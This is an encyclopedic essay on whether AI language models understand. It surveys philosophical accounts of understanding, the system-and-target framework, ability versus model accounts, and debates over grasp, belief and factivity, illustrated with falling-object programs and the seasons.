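# Whether AI can understand: grasping, seeing and comprehending in systems that are not persons

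## What it means to ask whether an AI understands

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now tutor students, summarise court rulings and comment on people's reasoning, and users often say that the systems understand what they are dealing with. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether they do, and about what understanding would require. Much of the disagreement concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether these models understand what they read and write.

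Suppose someone types a short argument into a chatbot: every law has a lawmaker, nature obeys laws, so nature has a lawmaker. The chatbot replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because "law" in the first premise means a rule that somebody lays down for others, and in the second it means a regularity in how things behave. Philosophers call this fault equivocation. The reply is correct, and a good tutor might have given it. But the argument is a stock example in logic teaching, and the chatbot may have reproduced something close to a textbook's comment on it. Did it understand the argument, and if so, in what sense?

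### A sentence, a reason, a subject

The question of whether an AI understands is unclear partly because "understand" takes several kinds of object. The question might be whether a chatbot understood the sentence "nature obeys laws", meaning whether it understood the words and how they fit together. This is linguistic understanding, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, interests philosophers of language more than it interests epistemologists, who study knowledge and related concepts.

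Or the question might be whether the chatbot understood why the argument fails. Understanding why means understanding the reason or cause of something. Some philosophers call this explanatory understanding, and most of them think it requires getting the reason right. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a man who believes that an arsonist burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. However coherent his explanation is, he doesn't understand why his house burned down.

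The question might also be whether an AI understands a whole subject, such as logic. Philosophers call this objectual understanding, and their examples include politics, quantum mechanics and the American Civil War. The philosopher Stephen Grimm suggests thinking of the thing understood as a system or structure whose parts depend on one another. This kind of understanding comes in degrees. We still say that an expert understands her field after she gets a minor detail wrong.

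Success with one of these objects doesn't guarantee success with another. Most adults understand the sentence "the moon's gravity causes the tides", far fewer could say why there are two high tides a day, and fewer still understand oceanography. In the same way, a chatbot could handle every sentence of the argument about laws, and even pick out the fault, with only a patchy command of logic as a subject. (People also say "I understand that the meeting is at two", but this usually reports a piece of knowledge and raises no special problem.)

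Understanding is also easy to confuse with intelligence, knowledge and consciousness. Intelligence is a general capacity for learning and solving problems, whereas understanding is always of something in particular, so a very intelligent person may understand nothing about chemistry. Knowledge can come in isolated pieces, whereas understanding seems to involve connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives Pritchard's case of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides, but who would still want to ask how it does so. A state is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be in it, and philosophers dispute whether understanding requires consciousness. Either way, the feeling of having understood is a poor guide to whether someone has. The psychologist Frank Keil has argued that people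 often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly wrong.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple processing units arranged in layers. The strengths of the connections between units are numbers called weights. The network takes in text as tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The network turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises each list layer by layer, based on the preceding text. The list for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier in the passage. The network then assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In the first stage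 of training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, over billions or trillions of examples. Developers then train the network further to follow instructions, to produce answers that human raters prefer and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, to reach correct answers in fields such as mathematics and programming. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a network produces the comment on the word "law" one token at a time.

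Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that describing a model as a next-token predictor is correct but doesn't settle whether it understands. The description applies equally to a model that gives an accurate medical diagnosis and to one that gives a ludicrous diagnosis, and it doesn't separate a robust procedure from a fragile shortcut. Keller and Eisenmann add that a simple training goal need not produce simple processing. They compare training to evolution, which rewards little more than survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This is a good reply to the claim that next-token prediction rules out understanding, though it doesn't show that a given model understands anything.

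### Which system, and what does it understand?

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues from philosophy, psychology and computer science propose a way to make such questions more exact. They treat understanding as a relation between a system, S, and a target, T. Every question then has the form "Does S understand T?", and nobody can answer it until S and T are specified. They want to stop people from using the same words to answer different questions, and they don't defend any one view of what the relation is.

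The target needs to be specified precisely because "language" could mean the meanings of words or the syntax of English. What counts as understanding may also change with the target, since understanding a programming language seems different from understanding a person. In the chatbot's case, T might be this one argument about laws or equivocation in general, and saying that the chatbot understands equivocation in general is a much bigger claim.

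Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels of system. A base system is a general technique or architecture, before any particular instance has been trained. The question of whether language models understand language belongs at this level, like the question of whether human beings, as a species, do. A trained system is one particular network, or several combined, with its weights frozen, such as a given version of GPT-4. The human parallel is the graduates of one language school. An embedded system is a trained system that can draw on outside help while it runs, such as a web search, a database, or a person who prompts it step by step. It is comparable to the same graduates with pencil and paper. A distributed system is a whole ensemble, which may understand something that none of its parts understands. We can ask, for example, whether the scientific community understands consciousness.

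The last two levels, embedded and distributed, can involve the same components. For example, the chatbot might at first accept the argument about laws and find the fault only after the user asks whether any word has changed its meaning. The embedded level concerns whether the model understood the argument, given that hint, while the distributed level concerns whether the user and the model understood it between them. They could easily have understood it together even if the model did not, because the user's hint supplied most of the insight.

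A finding at one level doesn't automatically carry over to another. A single model's failure on a test is weak evidence about language models as a class, and a success that depends on web search may show little about the model alone. Commercial products make the levels harder to distinguish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a product which passes queries between different models blurs their distinction between trained and distributed systems. An outsider often can't tell which S produced an answer.

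Chen and colleagues describe two core accounts of the understanding relation itself. On an ability account, to understand something is to be able to do certain things with it, such as answer questions about it, make predictions or solve problems. On a model account, to understand something is to have an internal representation that matches its structure and guides what one does. ("Model" here means a representation, as a map is a model of a city. A language model may or may not contain one.) Some writers combine the two accounts.

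Either account can add two further requirements. One is that the ability or representation must have arisen from the right sort of contact with the target. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". On this view, we find out what the label is about by looking at the training, in which people supplied pictures of strawberries for that class. The other requirement is subjective experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner observes that when a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't had a certain experience, not that she has the wrong definition of the word.

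These demands can conflict. Developers sometimes train models on text that other models generated. This can improve a model's performance, which is evidence of understanding on an ability account, while weakening the link between the model and the things the text is about.

### Two programs that predict a fall

Chen and colleagues have an imaginary example that shows how much turns on the choice of account. Two programs predict how far an object will fall in a given time. The first, LOOK-UP, stores measured falls for a finite list of times and returns the stored figure. The second, EQUATION, computes the distance from the formula

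d = ½gt²

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On the same test LOOK-UP gets 83 percent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 percent.

The table scores better than the law of physics because the measurements include the effect of air resistance, which the formula ignores. The formula gives ½ × 9.8 × 1² = 4.9 metres for one second and ½ × 9.8 × 2² = 19.6 metres for two. Suppose, for illustration, that a real ball dropped through air falls 4.9 metres in one second and 19.1 metres in two, and that the test accepts any answer within ten centimetres. Both programs would then be right for one second, but only LOOK-UP would be right for two.

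For a fall of half a second, EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 0.5² = 1.225 metres, which is very nearly correct because the air has hardly slowed the ball. If LOOK-UP holds figures only for whole seconds, it has nothing to return. EQUATION can also be adapted to the Moon, where g is about 1.6. Replacing 9.8 with 1.6 gives a fall of 3.2 metres in two seconds, but LOOK-UP has no corresponding number to change.

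Two imaginary scientists disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark says LOOK-UP does, because it does better on the test. Dr Decode says EQUATION does, because its internal structure captures something about how time and distance are related, which is at best implicit in a list of measurements. They may have read both programs line by line and checked every score together, so that neither knows anything about the programs that the other doesn't.

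Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about the role of the test. For Dr Benchmark, doing well on it is at least part of what understanding is, just as scoring more goals is what winning a football match is. For Dr Decode, it is only evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection. A fever makes an infection likely, but a person can have either without the other.

In its simplest form, Dr Benchmark's position is hard to defend, because the scores depend on which times the examiner chose. If the examiner added enough questions about half-seconds, EQUATION would overtake LOOK-UP without any change to either program, and it would be strange if understanding could pass from one to the other in that way. A defender of the ability account can avoid this result by saying that understanding is the wider ability to answer questions about falls correctly, including falls that weren't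 on the test. Chen and colleagues note that this version of the ability account can also favour EQUATION. But it makes the 83 percent evidence again, this time of a general ability, whereas for Dr Decode it was evidence of an internal structure. In both cases someone has to argue from the score to what it is supposed to indicate.

Model accounts have a version of the same difficulty. We would hesitate to say that a student understands Newton's law of gravitation if she constantly misapplied it, even if a brain scan showed that her brain encoded the law. A structure inside a system isn't enough if the system doesn't use it. The two added requirements are harder to apply to the example. If LOOK-UP's entries come from measurements, it has a direct link to real falling objects, though that link may be enough only for a narrow target (these falls, in this air). The example doesn't specify where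 EQUATION came from. An experience requirement doesn't readily distinguish the two programs.

Actual AI systems raise the same kind of dispute. The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* described in 2025 how Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan. The model gave accurate directions 99 percent of the time, but the map the researchers tried to reconstruct from its answers had invented roads and diagonal routes across the city's grid. Whether the model understood Manhattan depends on whether giving accurate directions is what understanding consists of or only evidence of it. Chen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about GPT-4, which they say can score within the top 10 percent on the American bar exam. A high score is reasonable evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because people who score well also tend to have relevant training and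 the ability to handle new cases. GPT-4 could get the same score without that training or ability, and it would then be a mistake to infer understanding from the score as we do for graduates.

Whether an AI understands matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on its answer. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing patient. Even a 95 percent score on a diagnostic benchmark would not be enough for her to know whether to trust it this time, because the model could have earned much of that score through shortcuts. She could check its record on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on the cause of the illness, which is what she wanted the model to identify. They conclude that she needs some idea of how the model reached its answer, and that any adequate description of a trustworthy process will involve the notion of understanding, whether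 or not she uses the word. The first claim seems right, but the second is more open to dispute, since a critic could accept that the doctor needs to tell sound processes from unsound ones and still reserve "understanding" for something more.

The chatbot's comment on "law", like a correct answer about a two-second fall, could be either stored or worked out, and the words could be identical in both cases. The same worry is behind John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book. The closest equivalent to the half-second question would be an argument that no textbook discusses, in which a different word changes its meaning between the premises.

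## Definitions of understanding and the words they rest on

Suppose the chatbot passes that last test and finds the word that changes meaning in an argument nobody has written about. Most philosophers who have tried to define understanding would still ask whether it grasped why the argument fails. They usually use "grasp" for what understanding requires beyond a correct answer, though some prefer "see" or "comprehend" and others think "know" is enough. They were nearly always writing about people, so they rarely had to say whether anything else could do these things.

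### Seven definitions

Linda Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, defines understanding as a state of comprehending nonpropositional structures of reality. A proposition is what a that-clause expresses, such as that the fuse has blown. Zagzebski's structures are things like cars, pieces of music and people's characters, which we often take in through a diagram or a mental picture. The definition rests on the word "comprehend". A street map shares Manhattan's structure but doesn't comprehend it, so comprehending must be more than having a matching structure. It seems to presuppose someone to whom the structure makes sense. Zagzebski also holds that understanding is transparent, meaning roughly that people who have it can tell that they do.

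Jonathan Kvanvig and Catherine Elgin also start from whole subjects, but they define understanding with the word "grasp". Kvanvig's 2003 book, *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, defines it as having a body of information and grasping the explanatory connections within it, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. One of his examples is the long dominance of the Comanches on the southern plains of North America. A student might memorise every relevant fact about it and still miss how the facts explain it. Kvanvig also wants the information to consist of justified beliefs, which presupposes a believer. Dellsén's *Understanding without Justification or Belief* quotes Elgin as saying that understanding something involves grasping how it fits into, and gets its justification from, "a more comprehensive understanding that embeds it", which presupposes someone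 who already understands a good deal.

Michael Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, gives the shortest definition, which he calls the simple view: one understands a phenomenon scientifically if and only if one grasps a correct explanation of it. An explanation, for him, is a set of propositions with a certain structure, such as an argument from laws of nature. To grasp it is to grasp that the propositions are true and that they fit together in the required way. Since the rest of the definition concerns the explanation, "grasp" is the only word that sets a condition on whoever understands.

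Kareem Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, holds something much like the simple view, with "know" in place of "grasp". Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, defends the idea, which goes back at least to Aristotle, that we understand why something happened when we know its cause. He uses "cause" broadly, to cover any way one thing depends on another, as when a painting is beautiful because of its colours. Both philosophers presuppose a knower, who on the standard analysis has beliefs that are true and justified.

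Finnur Dellsén keeps "grasp" and requires that what one grasps be approximately true, but he drops the requirements of belief and justification. The one who understands need only have mastered the explanation and be able to treat something as given while explaining something else. Lynch reports in *Understanding and Coming to Understand* that many philosophers instead take understanding to be a distinctive kind of knowledge that involves grasping how things depend on one another.

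All of these words have a thin reading, which something that isn't a person might satisfy, and a thick one, which it couldn't:

| Word | A reading a non-person could satisfy | A reading it could not satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Recognises the parts of an explanation in new cases and uses them correctly | Performs a conscious act of the kind only a person performs |
| See | Gives correct answers about how one thing would change if another did | Has the experience, as a person does, of its becoming obvious that one thing depends on another |
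| Comprehend | Has a representation that matches a structure and guides what the system does | Is aware, as a person, of making sense of the structure |
| Know | Holds true information from a reliable source and can use it | Has a person's right to assert something, and a person's duty to defend it |
| Believe | Stores something as true and reasons from it | Gives a person's sincere assent, and feels that the thing is true |
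| Accept | Uses something as a premise for a given task | Decides, as a responsible person, to adopt it as a premise |
| Justify | Has information that good evidence or a reliable process supports | Reflects on its own grounds and answers for them as a person |

The last column excludes non-persons partly because it contains the word "person". Without that word, several of the entries require only consciousness. A dog is presumably conscious, though few people would call it a person, so consciousness and personhood are different requirements and a definition may include only one of them.

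It isn't always clear from a text which column its author had in mind. In 2013 Strevens described a man who grasps that the cat is on the mat as "entirely conscious" of the cat, the mat and the relation between them. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), he says instead that grasp is an ability, which we keep when we turn out the lights or go to sleep. The word has the same role in the same definition, but his account of it has moved a long way from the right-hand column towards the left.

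### The circle, and three ways out of it

Dictionaries define "grasp", in the relevant sense, as "understand" or "comprehend". "Comprehend" comes from a Latin verb for seizing hold of something, so it is the same metaphor in an older language. "See" is circular too, since to see why an argument fails is just to understand why it fails. Grimm complained in his dissertation, *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* (2005), that what the seeing or grasping involves is "usually left to the imagination". Defining understanding as grasping therefore does not help someone find out whether a chatbot understands, because "grasp" is itself defined as "understand".

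Strevens accepts that grasping is a kind of understanding but denies that his definition is circular. You can understand that the cat is on the mat without understanding why it's there. The simple view uses understanding that something is so to define understanding why it is so, and since the two are distinct, the definition doesn't presuppose what it defines. This defence of the definition is good, but it helps less with AI, because anyone who doubts that a chatbot understands why an argument fails is likely to doubt that it understands that the argument fails.

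In 2013 Strevens took this first kind of understanding as basic. He called it "the fundamental relation between mind and world" and said that the question of its nature was perhaps the deepest in philosophy, but he didn't try to answer it. Every theory has to leave some words unexplained, and that is fine if everyone can recognise the clear cases. We mostly can with people but not with machines, so a definition that takes grasp as basic doesn't settle whether machines understand.

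A second solution is to replace the metaphor with something we can describe. In his later paper, Strevens calls grasp "a metaphor, a mystery" and proposes that to grasp a property is to be able to recognise its instances. He describes a physics student learning why a block slides down a slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, and the slope pushes back at right angles to its surface. The student has learned by rote to draw the second force for slopes, and she always draws it correctly there. Given a new arrangement of objects, she omits such forces or misplaces them. Strevens says she knows the explanation of the block's movement but has only a weak grasp of one of its components. When the idea finally "clicks", she can place the forces in an unlimited range of cases, and on his account this new ability is her new grasp.

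Grasp in this sense comes in degrees, depending on how accurately someone recognises instances and how varied those instances are. She must also be able to recognise them without help from other people. In the post-war decades, physicists hired people to scan photographs of particle tracks, and a good scanner could pick out protons without knowing what a proton was. Strevens says this skill added little to the scanners' grasp, because they had no idea how to produce the photographs. By that standard, a system that receives only text may have a poor grasp of dogs, since it relies on people to describe dogs in words. But an argument already consists of words, so a chatbot that reads one has direct access to it.

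Strevens refines his account to deal with recognition by rote. Call a prime number between 15 and 30 a "thrime". Someone who has memorised the list 17, 19, 23, 29 but has never learned the definition can recognise every thrime, yet hardly grasps what a thrime is. Strevens argues that she thinks about thrimes through the word and recognises them through the list, and that the two have almost nothing to do with each other. A chatbot that matched the argument about laws against a stored list of stock fallacies would be in much the same position. Strevens doesn't discuss AI, but his account treats sense organs and artificial detectors alike and doesn't require the thinker to be a person. It does require a thinker who can represent the property, and someone could still deny that a chatbot is such a thinker.

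The remaining way out is to drop "grasp" in favour of "know". According to Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, philosophers of science generally agree that understanding is a species of knowledge, while nearly every major epistemologist who has considered the claim has rejected it. One difficulty is that knowledge can be too cheap. Imagine that a reliable teacher tells a student that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws about the orbits of planets. The student now knows Newton's laws, and knows that they entail Kepler's, but has no idea how the entailment goes. Strevens says that she doesn't understand Kepler's laws, and this seems right. (Khalifa may have a reply, since his "scientific knowledge" is richer than the ordinary kind.)

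Grimm also has an answer, which uses another of Pritchard's examples, in which a fire chief tells a child that faulty wiring burned down his house. The child could simply accept this and be ready to repeat it to his friends, or he could see that the house wouldn't have burned if the wiring had been sound. Grimm counts both as ways of knowing the cause, and says the second is enough for some understanding. The fire chief understands more, because he also knows how bad wiring starts a fire. Similarly, someone who knows that chopping onions makes her eyes water has a little understanding of why they water, and a chemist who can name the sulphur compounds has a lot.

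But Grimm describes the better way of knowing as "seeing or grasping" how the cause and the effect are related, which brings back the word that knowledge was supposed to replace. His account avoids being circular because he also says what such a person can typically do, which is to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, an idea he takes from the philosopher James Woodward. Alison Hills builds her whole definition out of several abilities of this kind. The knowledge route therefore seems to work only to the extent that it borrows from the replacement route. One could test a machine for both replacements, recognising instances and answering what-if questions.

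### Does understanding require belief?

Definitions of understanding based on knowledge raise a separate problem for AI, because knowledge is usually taken to require belief, and Chen and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether current AI systems have any beliefs. They suggest that such definitions could let machines have some other kind of representation instead, with the same causal or explanatory content. Dellsén argues, without machines in mind, that understanding doesn't require belief at all. If he is right, dropping the belief requirement for machines wouldn't lower the standard for understanding.

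He relies on L. J. Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. You believe something if you are disposed to feel that it is true when the matter comes up. You accept it if you adopt a policy of treating it as given when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. For the purposes of a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without feeling that he is.

Dellsén then imagines Carrie, a physicist in a world where string theory is true. She is one of the leading experts on the theory and uses it to explain many phenomena, but she has doubts about its methods and isn't disposed to feel that it is even approximately true. She can explain everything that a colleague who believes the theory can. Dellsén concludes that she understands the fundamental structure of her world without believing the theory that describes it.

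*Understanding without Justification and Belief?* (Park 2018) lists several drawbacks of this view. One is that we could no longer infer any claim about the world from what we understand. Another involves Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it". Carrie would apparently have to say "Matter behaves like this because it consists of strings, but I don't believe that it does". She could avoid this by adding "according to string theory", but that suggests a better objection. Perhaps Carrie understands only string theory, as a historian of chemistry understands phlogiston theory, and won't understand her world until she takes the theory to describe it. So her case doesn't seem to settle the matter.

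For AI, we may not need to settle whether understanding requires belief. Much depends on what belief is. If believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, a system without feelings has no beliefs, but Carrie is then a fairly strong reason to think that understanding doesn't require them. If believing something only means storing it and reasoning from it, Carrie does believe string theory, at least while she is at work, and some machines may have beliefs too. To rule out machines by appeal to belief, a critic needs an account of belief that still includes Carrie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a common view of belief as assent, or saying "Yes" to a proposition, which might serve if the critic can say what assent involves.

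Acceptance has requirements too. A language model that is told to assume the wiring was faulty, and works out what follows, is using a premise for a task. But Cohen defines acceptance in terms of adopting a policy, which can sound like a decision an agent makes for its own reasons. On that reading, acceptance might be harder for a machine than belief.

Dellsén also argues that understanding doesn't require justification. In one of his cases, Alice has failed every school assignment this year. She then studies geometry for the first time, has a knack for it, and proves Pythagoras's theorem without help. The proof feels no different to her from her earlier attempts, which were all wrong, so she has good reason to think this one is wrong too. Her belief in the theorem is unjustified, but she can follow how each step leads to the next, and Dellsén says she clearly understands the theorem. In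 another case, Bernie, a retired mechanic, listens to a convicted con man describe how his car broke down. Bernie isn't justified in trusting him, but the description happens to be accurate, and Bernie correctly works out from it that the timing belt has snapped.

These cases are directed against Kvanvig's view that grasping how things fit together is itself a reason to believe them. Dellsén replies that other evidence can cancel this reason without weakening the grasp. Here that evidence is Alice's school record, which is not part of the proof, and the con man's record, which is not part of the explanation of the breakdown. Alice's case is more convincing because she has everything she needs for the proof in front of her. Bernie depends on a stranger for the facts, so one might say that he understands only what would be wrong with a car that behaved like that.

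If Dellsén is right about Alice, a language model with a bad record in geometry could still understand the one theorem it gets right, provided it follows how the steps lead to the conclusion. Its record would give users a reason not to trust the proof, but whether the model understands the theorem is a separate question, on which the record bears less directly.

### Does what one understands have to be true?

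On Strevens's view, understanding is factive, which means that a person understands something only if what they believe about it is true or nearly true. Creationists who hold that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year may have a detailed, coherent story and feel that they understand how the canyon formed. Strevens says they don't, because the story is false.

Elgin's objection is that scientists seem to understand a great deal by means of falsehoods. Le Bihan, in *Enlightening falsehoods*, observes that much scientific work consists in constructing and testing models that scientists know to misrepresent the world. Textbooks describe blocks sliding down planes without friction, and no such plane exists. On a plane tilted at an angle θ, the acceleration a of a sliding block is

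a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

where g is again 9.8 metres per second squared and μ is a number that measures the friction. At 30 degrees the frictionless model sets μ to zero and gives 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9 metres per second squared. If the real plane is slippery, with μ at 0.02, the true figure is 9.8 × (0.5 − 0.02 × 0.866), or about 4.7. The model is wrong about the friction and slightly wrong about the acceleration, but a student who has mastered it surely understands something about why the block slides.

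Factivists reply that the student's understanding doesn't come from the false part. Strevens argues that an idealized model has to be translated before we can judge whether it is correct. When a physicist says "there is no friction", she means that friction makes no difference to what she is explaining. If she is explaining why the block slides down at all, her claim is true of the slippery plane, but it would be false of a plane rough enough to hold the block in place, with μ at 0.6. If she is explaining the block's acceleration to the nearest tenth, her claim is false even of the slippery plane. The same false sentence can stand for a true claim or a false one, depending on the plane and the question.

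Factivity would be an empty requirement if any falsehood could, with enough ingenuity, be translated into a truth. The examples of the rough plane and the creationists suggest that some can't be, since no reasonable translation of "a flood did it in a year" comes out true. A non-factivist can still answer that many people reason well with idealized models and never think about the translation. That may be true, but a student who says "assume no friction" with no idea when the assumption fails has a rather poor understanding of sliding blocks. On balance the factivist reply looks sound, provided that people can show that they understand the translation by what they do, without having to state it.

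This requirement matters for AI in a different way from belief, because it concerns the match between a representation and the world and does not refer to persons. EQUATION, the program that computes falls from a formula, also contains an idealization, since it ignores the air. If the formula is taken to mean that the air makes no difference when the result is rounded to the nearest ten centimetres, it was correct for a one-second fall and incorrect for a two-second fall. The invented roads in the Manhattan model's map are harder to defend. A frictionless plane stands in for a true claim about friction, but it is hard to think of a true claim that a non-existent road stands in for, and the road might matter to a driver who needed a detour.

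Strevens says, however, that what an idealized sentence claims can depend on the intentions of the person using it. EQUATION presumably has no intentions, so its programmer or user has to supply them. A chatbot that could say when friction starts to matter would at least be doing what we expect of a student who uses the idealization properly.

Strevens also allows for two weaker uses of "understand" that don't require truth. In a narrow sense, which he thinks we almost never use, the creationists understand the canyon's formation if their story has the right form for an explanation. We can also understand a false theory by being able to explain things with it, as high-school graduates do with Newtonian physics. A chatbot that explains burning in terms of phlogiston, as an eighteenth-century chemist would have, might understand the phlogiston theory, but neither it nor the chemist would thereby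 understand burning.

### An argument from the definition

If understanding is grasping, it can seem that there is a quick way to settle the matter:

1. Understanding is grasping.
2. Grasping is a mental act of persons.
3. No AI is a person.
4. So no AI understands.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise has good support in the literature, as long as "grasping" means whatever connection to an explanation gives someone understanding. The third is true of current systems by ordinary legal and social standards. But some philosophical definitions make understanding part of being a person, and on those definitions this premise, too, presupposes the conclusion.

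The main problem is the second premise. Strevens does speak of a "mental act", but his definition is about individuals, and he says nothing to show that only persons can perform the act. A defender of the argument might make "of persons" part of the meaning of "grasping". The first premise then means that only persons understand, which anyone who doubted the conclusion will also doubt. The defender could reply that "grasping" in the first premise just means the relation to an explanation that produces understanding, which everyone accepts. But then the word has different meanings in the two premises, which is the same fault as in the argument about laws and lawmakers.

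The second premise could instead be a generalisation from experience, that every known case of grasping has been an act of a person. Even if we ignore animals, we can infer little from this about new kinds of system. Only people once did calculations, some of them in jobs with the title "computer", but machines now do them too.

To make the premise informative, its defender has to name a feature, argue that grasping requires it, and show that AI systems lack it. She might say that grasping is a conscious experience, as David Bourget has argued, and that no current system is conscious. This would be a real argument, and someone could dispute either claim for reasons unrelated to the definition of "grasp". It would also make "person" redundant, since the conclusion would depend only on whether a system has the feature. If she thinks that being a person matters in its own right, she needs a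 separate argument for that, because the definitions of understanding don't supply one.

### Banning the word

Some of the disagreement about whether AI can understand may be only about the word. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a test for this. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a part of their original dispute that they still disagree about. If they find nothing, the dispute was probably just verbal. When the word is "understand", they also have to give up "grasp", "see" and "comprehend", or the same dispute will continue in those words.

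Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree about the two programs' scores and about how each program works, and they would probably agree about which program to use for which job. They disagree only about whether LOOK-UP's higher score or EQUATION's formula deserves the name "understanding".

A dispute about the chatbot and the argument about laws is likely to end differently. Suppose Ana says the chatbot understood the argument, Ben says it didn't, and neither may use the word "understood". Ben might say that the chatbot would miss the same fault if the shifting word were "free" or "right", which they can check. He might say that nothing inside it keeps the two meanings of "law" apart, which is harder to check. He might concede both points to Ana but say that the chatbot's words aren't connected to laws, or to anything else. Or he might say that there's nothing it is like to be the chatbot, or that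 its comment isn't anybody's judgement and nobody vouches for it.

Ana could agree with several of these and could disagree with any of them, though each disagreement would need different evidence. If she had meant only that the chatbot would find the fault in new arguments, and Ben had meant only that it has no experiences, both could be right, because they meant different things by "understand".

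Ana and Ben might also agree on all these points and still describe the chatbot differently. Usually that will be a verbal dispute, though perhaps not a trivial one, since people who hear that a system "understands" their medical records may rely on it more than they should. The exception is someone who takes grasp as basic, as Strevens did in 2013. If Ben says that the chatbot lacks grasp and that no other words can express what he means, the ban can't show that he's wrong, because it leaves him no way to state his view. But he still has to explain to Ana how he can tell that she has grasp and the chatbot doesn't.

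## Understanding as an ability

Ben can presumably tell from what Ana can do that she grasps why the argument about laws fails. She can find the same fault in another argument, repair this one by replacing "law" with a clearer word, and say what would have to be different for the conclusion to follow. On an ability account, her grasp consists of these abilities and isn't something further that they are signs of, so a chatbot that had them all would also grasp why the argument fails.

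### Turing, Wittgenstein and Ryle

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. One standard for passing, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, is that an average judge has no more than a 70 percent chance of getting this right after five minutes. The philosopher Ned Block reads Turing as defining intelligence for both people and machines. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, instead thinks Turing meant only that passing is enough for intelligence, and that Turing would have accepted that a program could act intelligently without being able to talk.

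The test's weakness is that its result depends on how gullible the judge is, and whether a machine understands can't depend on that. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block recalls a short program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

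In an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another watches and suddenly says "Now I can go on". The formula n² + n − 1 may have come to him, he may have noticed that the differences were 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he may have simply continued the series without thinking anything in particular. Wittgenstein argues that none of these events is the understanding, because the formula could come to someone who had no idea how to use it. A natural conclusion is that understanding the series is being able to continue it, though Wittgenstein didn't offer this as a theory. If he's right about the inner events, we can't deny that a machine understands the series merely because no formula ever "comes to" it.

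Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so. He describes a drunk at a chessboard who happens to make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators call it luck, because most of his other moves break the rules or have nothing to do with the position. They reach this verdict by looking at more of his play, without any theory of what went on in his head. Ryle treated many mental words as names for dispositions, and he held that a glass's brittleness isn't a hidden cause of its breaking, only the fact that it breaks easily. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that recent writers have often misread him, so it's safer to borrow his examples than to credit him with a modern ability account.)

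### What someone who understands can do

"Being able to do things with an explanation" is a vague phrase, but Alison Hills lists six such abilities for understanding why. The seasons can illustrate them. The Earth's axis is tilted about 23.4 degrees from upright and points in the same direction all year. The northern half leans away from the Sun in December and towards it in June, so in June the Sun climbs higher there and stays up longer.

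| Ability on Hills's list | What it would be for the seasons |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Watch a teacher carry a leaning globe around a lamp, and say which half has summer |
| Give the explanation in one's own words | Explain it to a child without repeating the textbook |
| Infer the fact from the reason | Learn only that the axis leans, and work out that June and December should differ |
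| Infer a similar fact from a similar reason | Learn that another planet's axis is almost upright, and expect faint seasons |
| Give the reason for the fact | Explain a warm July in Prague by the lean of the axis |
| Give a similar reason for a similar fact | Learn that both halves of another planet warm up together, and suspect that its distance from its star changes |

Many people believe that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. They can repeat this explanation and even put it in their own words, but they go wrong when asked about Australia, where January is a summer month. A student who has memorised "the tilt causes the seasons" can give the right reason but may have no idea what seasons to expect on another planet.

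Hills calls these abilities, taken together, cognitive control. Someone who has it can work from the reason to the fact and from the fact to the reason, even in somewhat different cases, rather than just accept that the two are linked. This explains why a teacher can give a student knowledge of the cause in one sentence but usually can't give her understanding that way.

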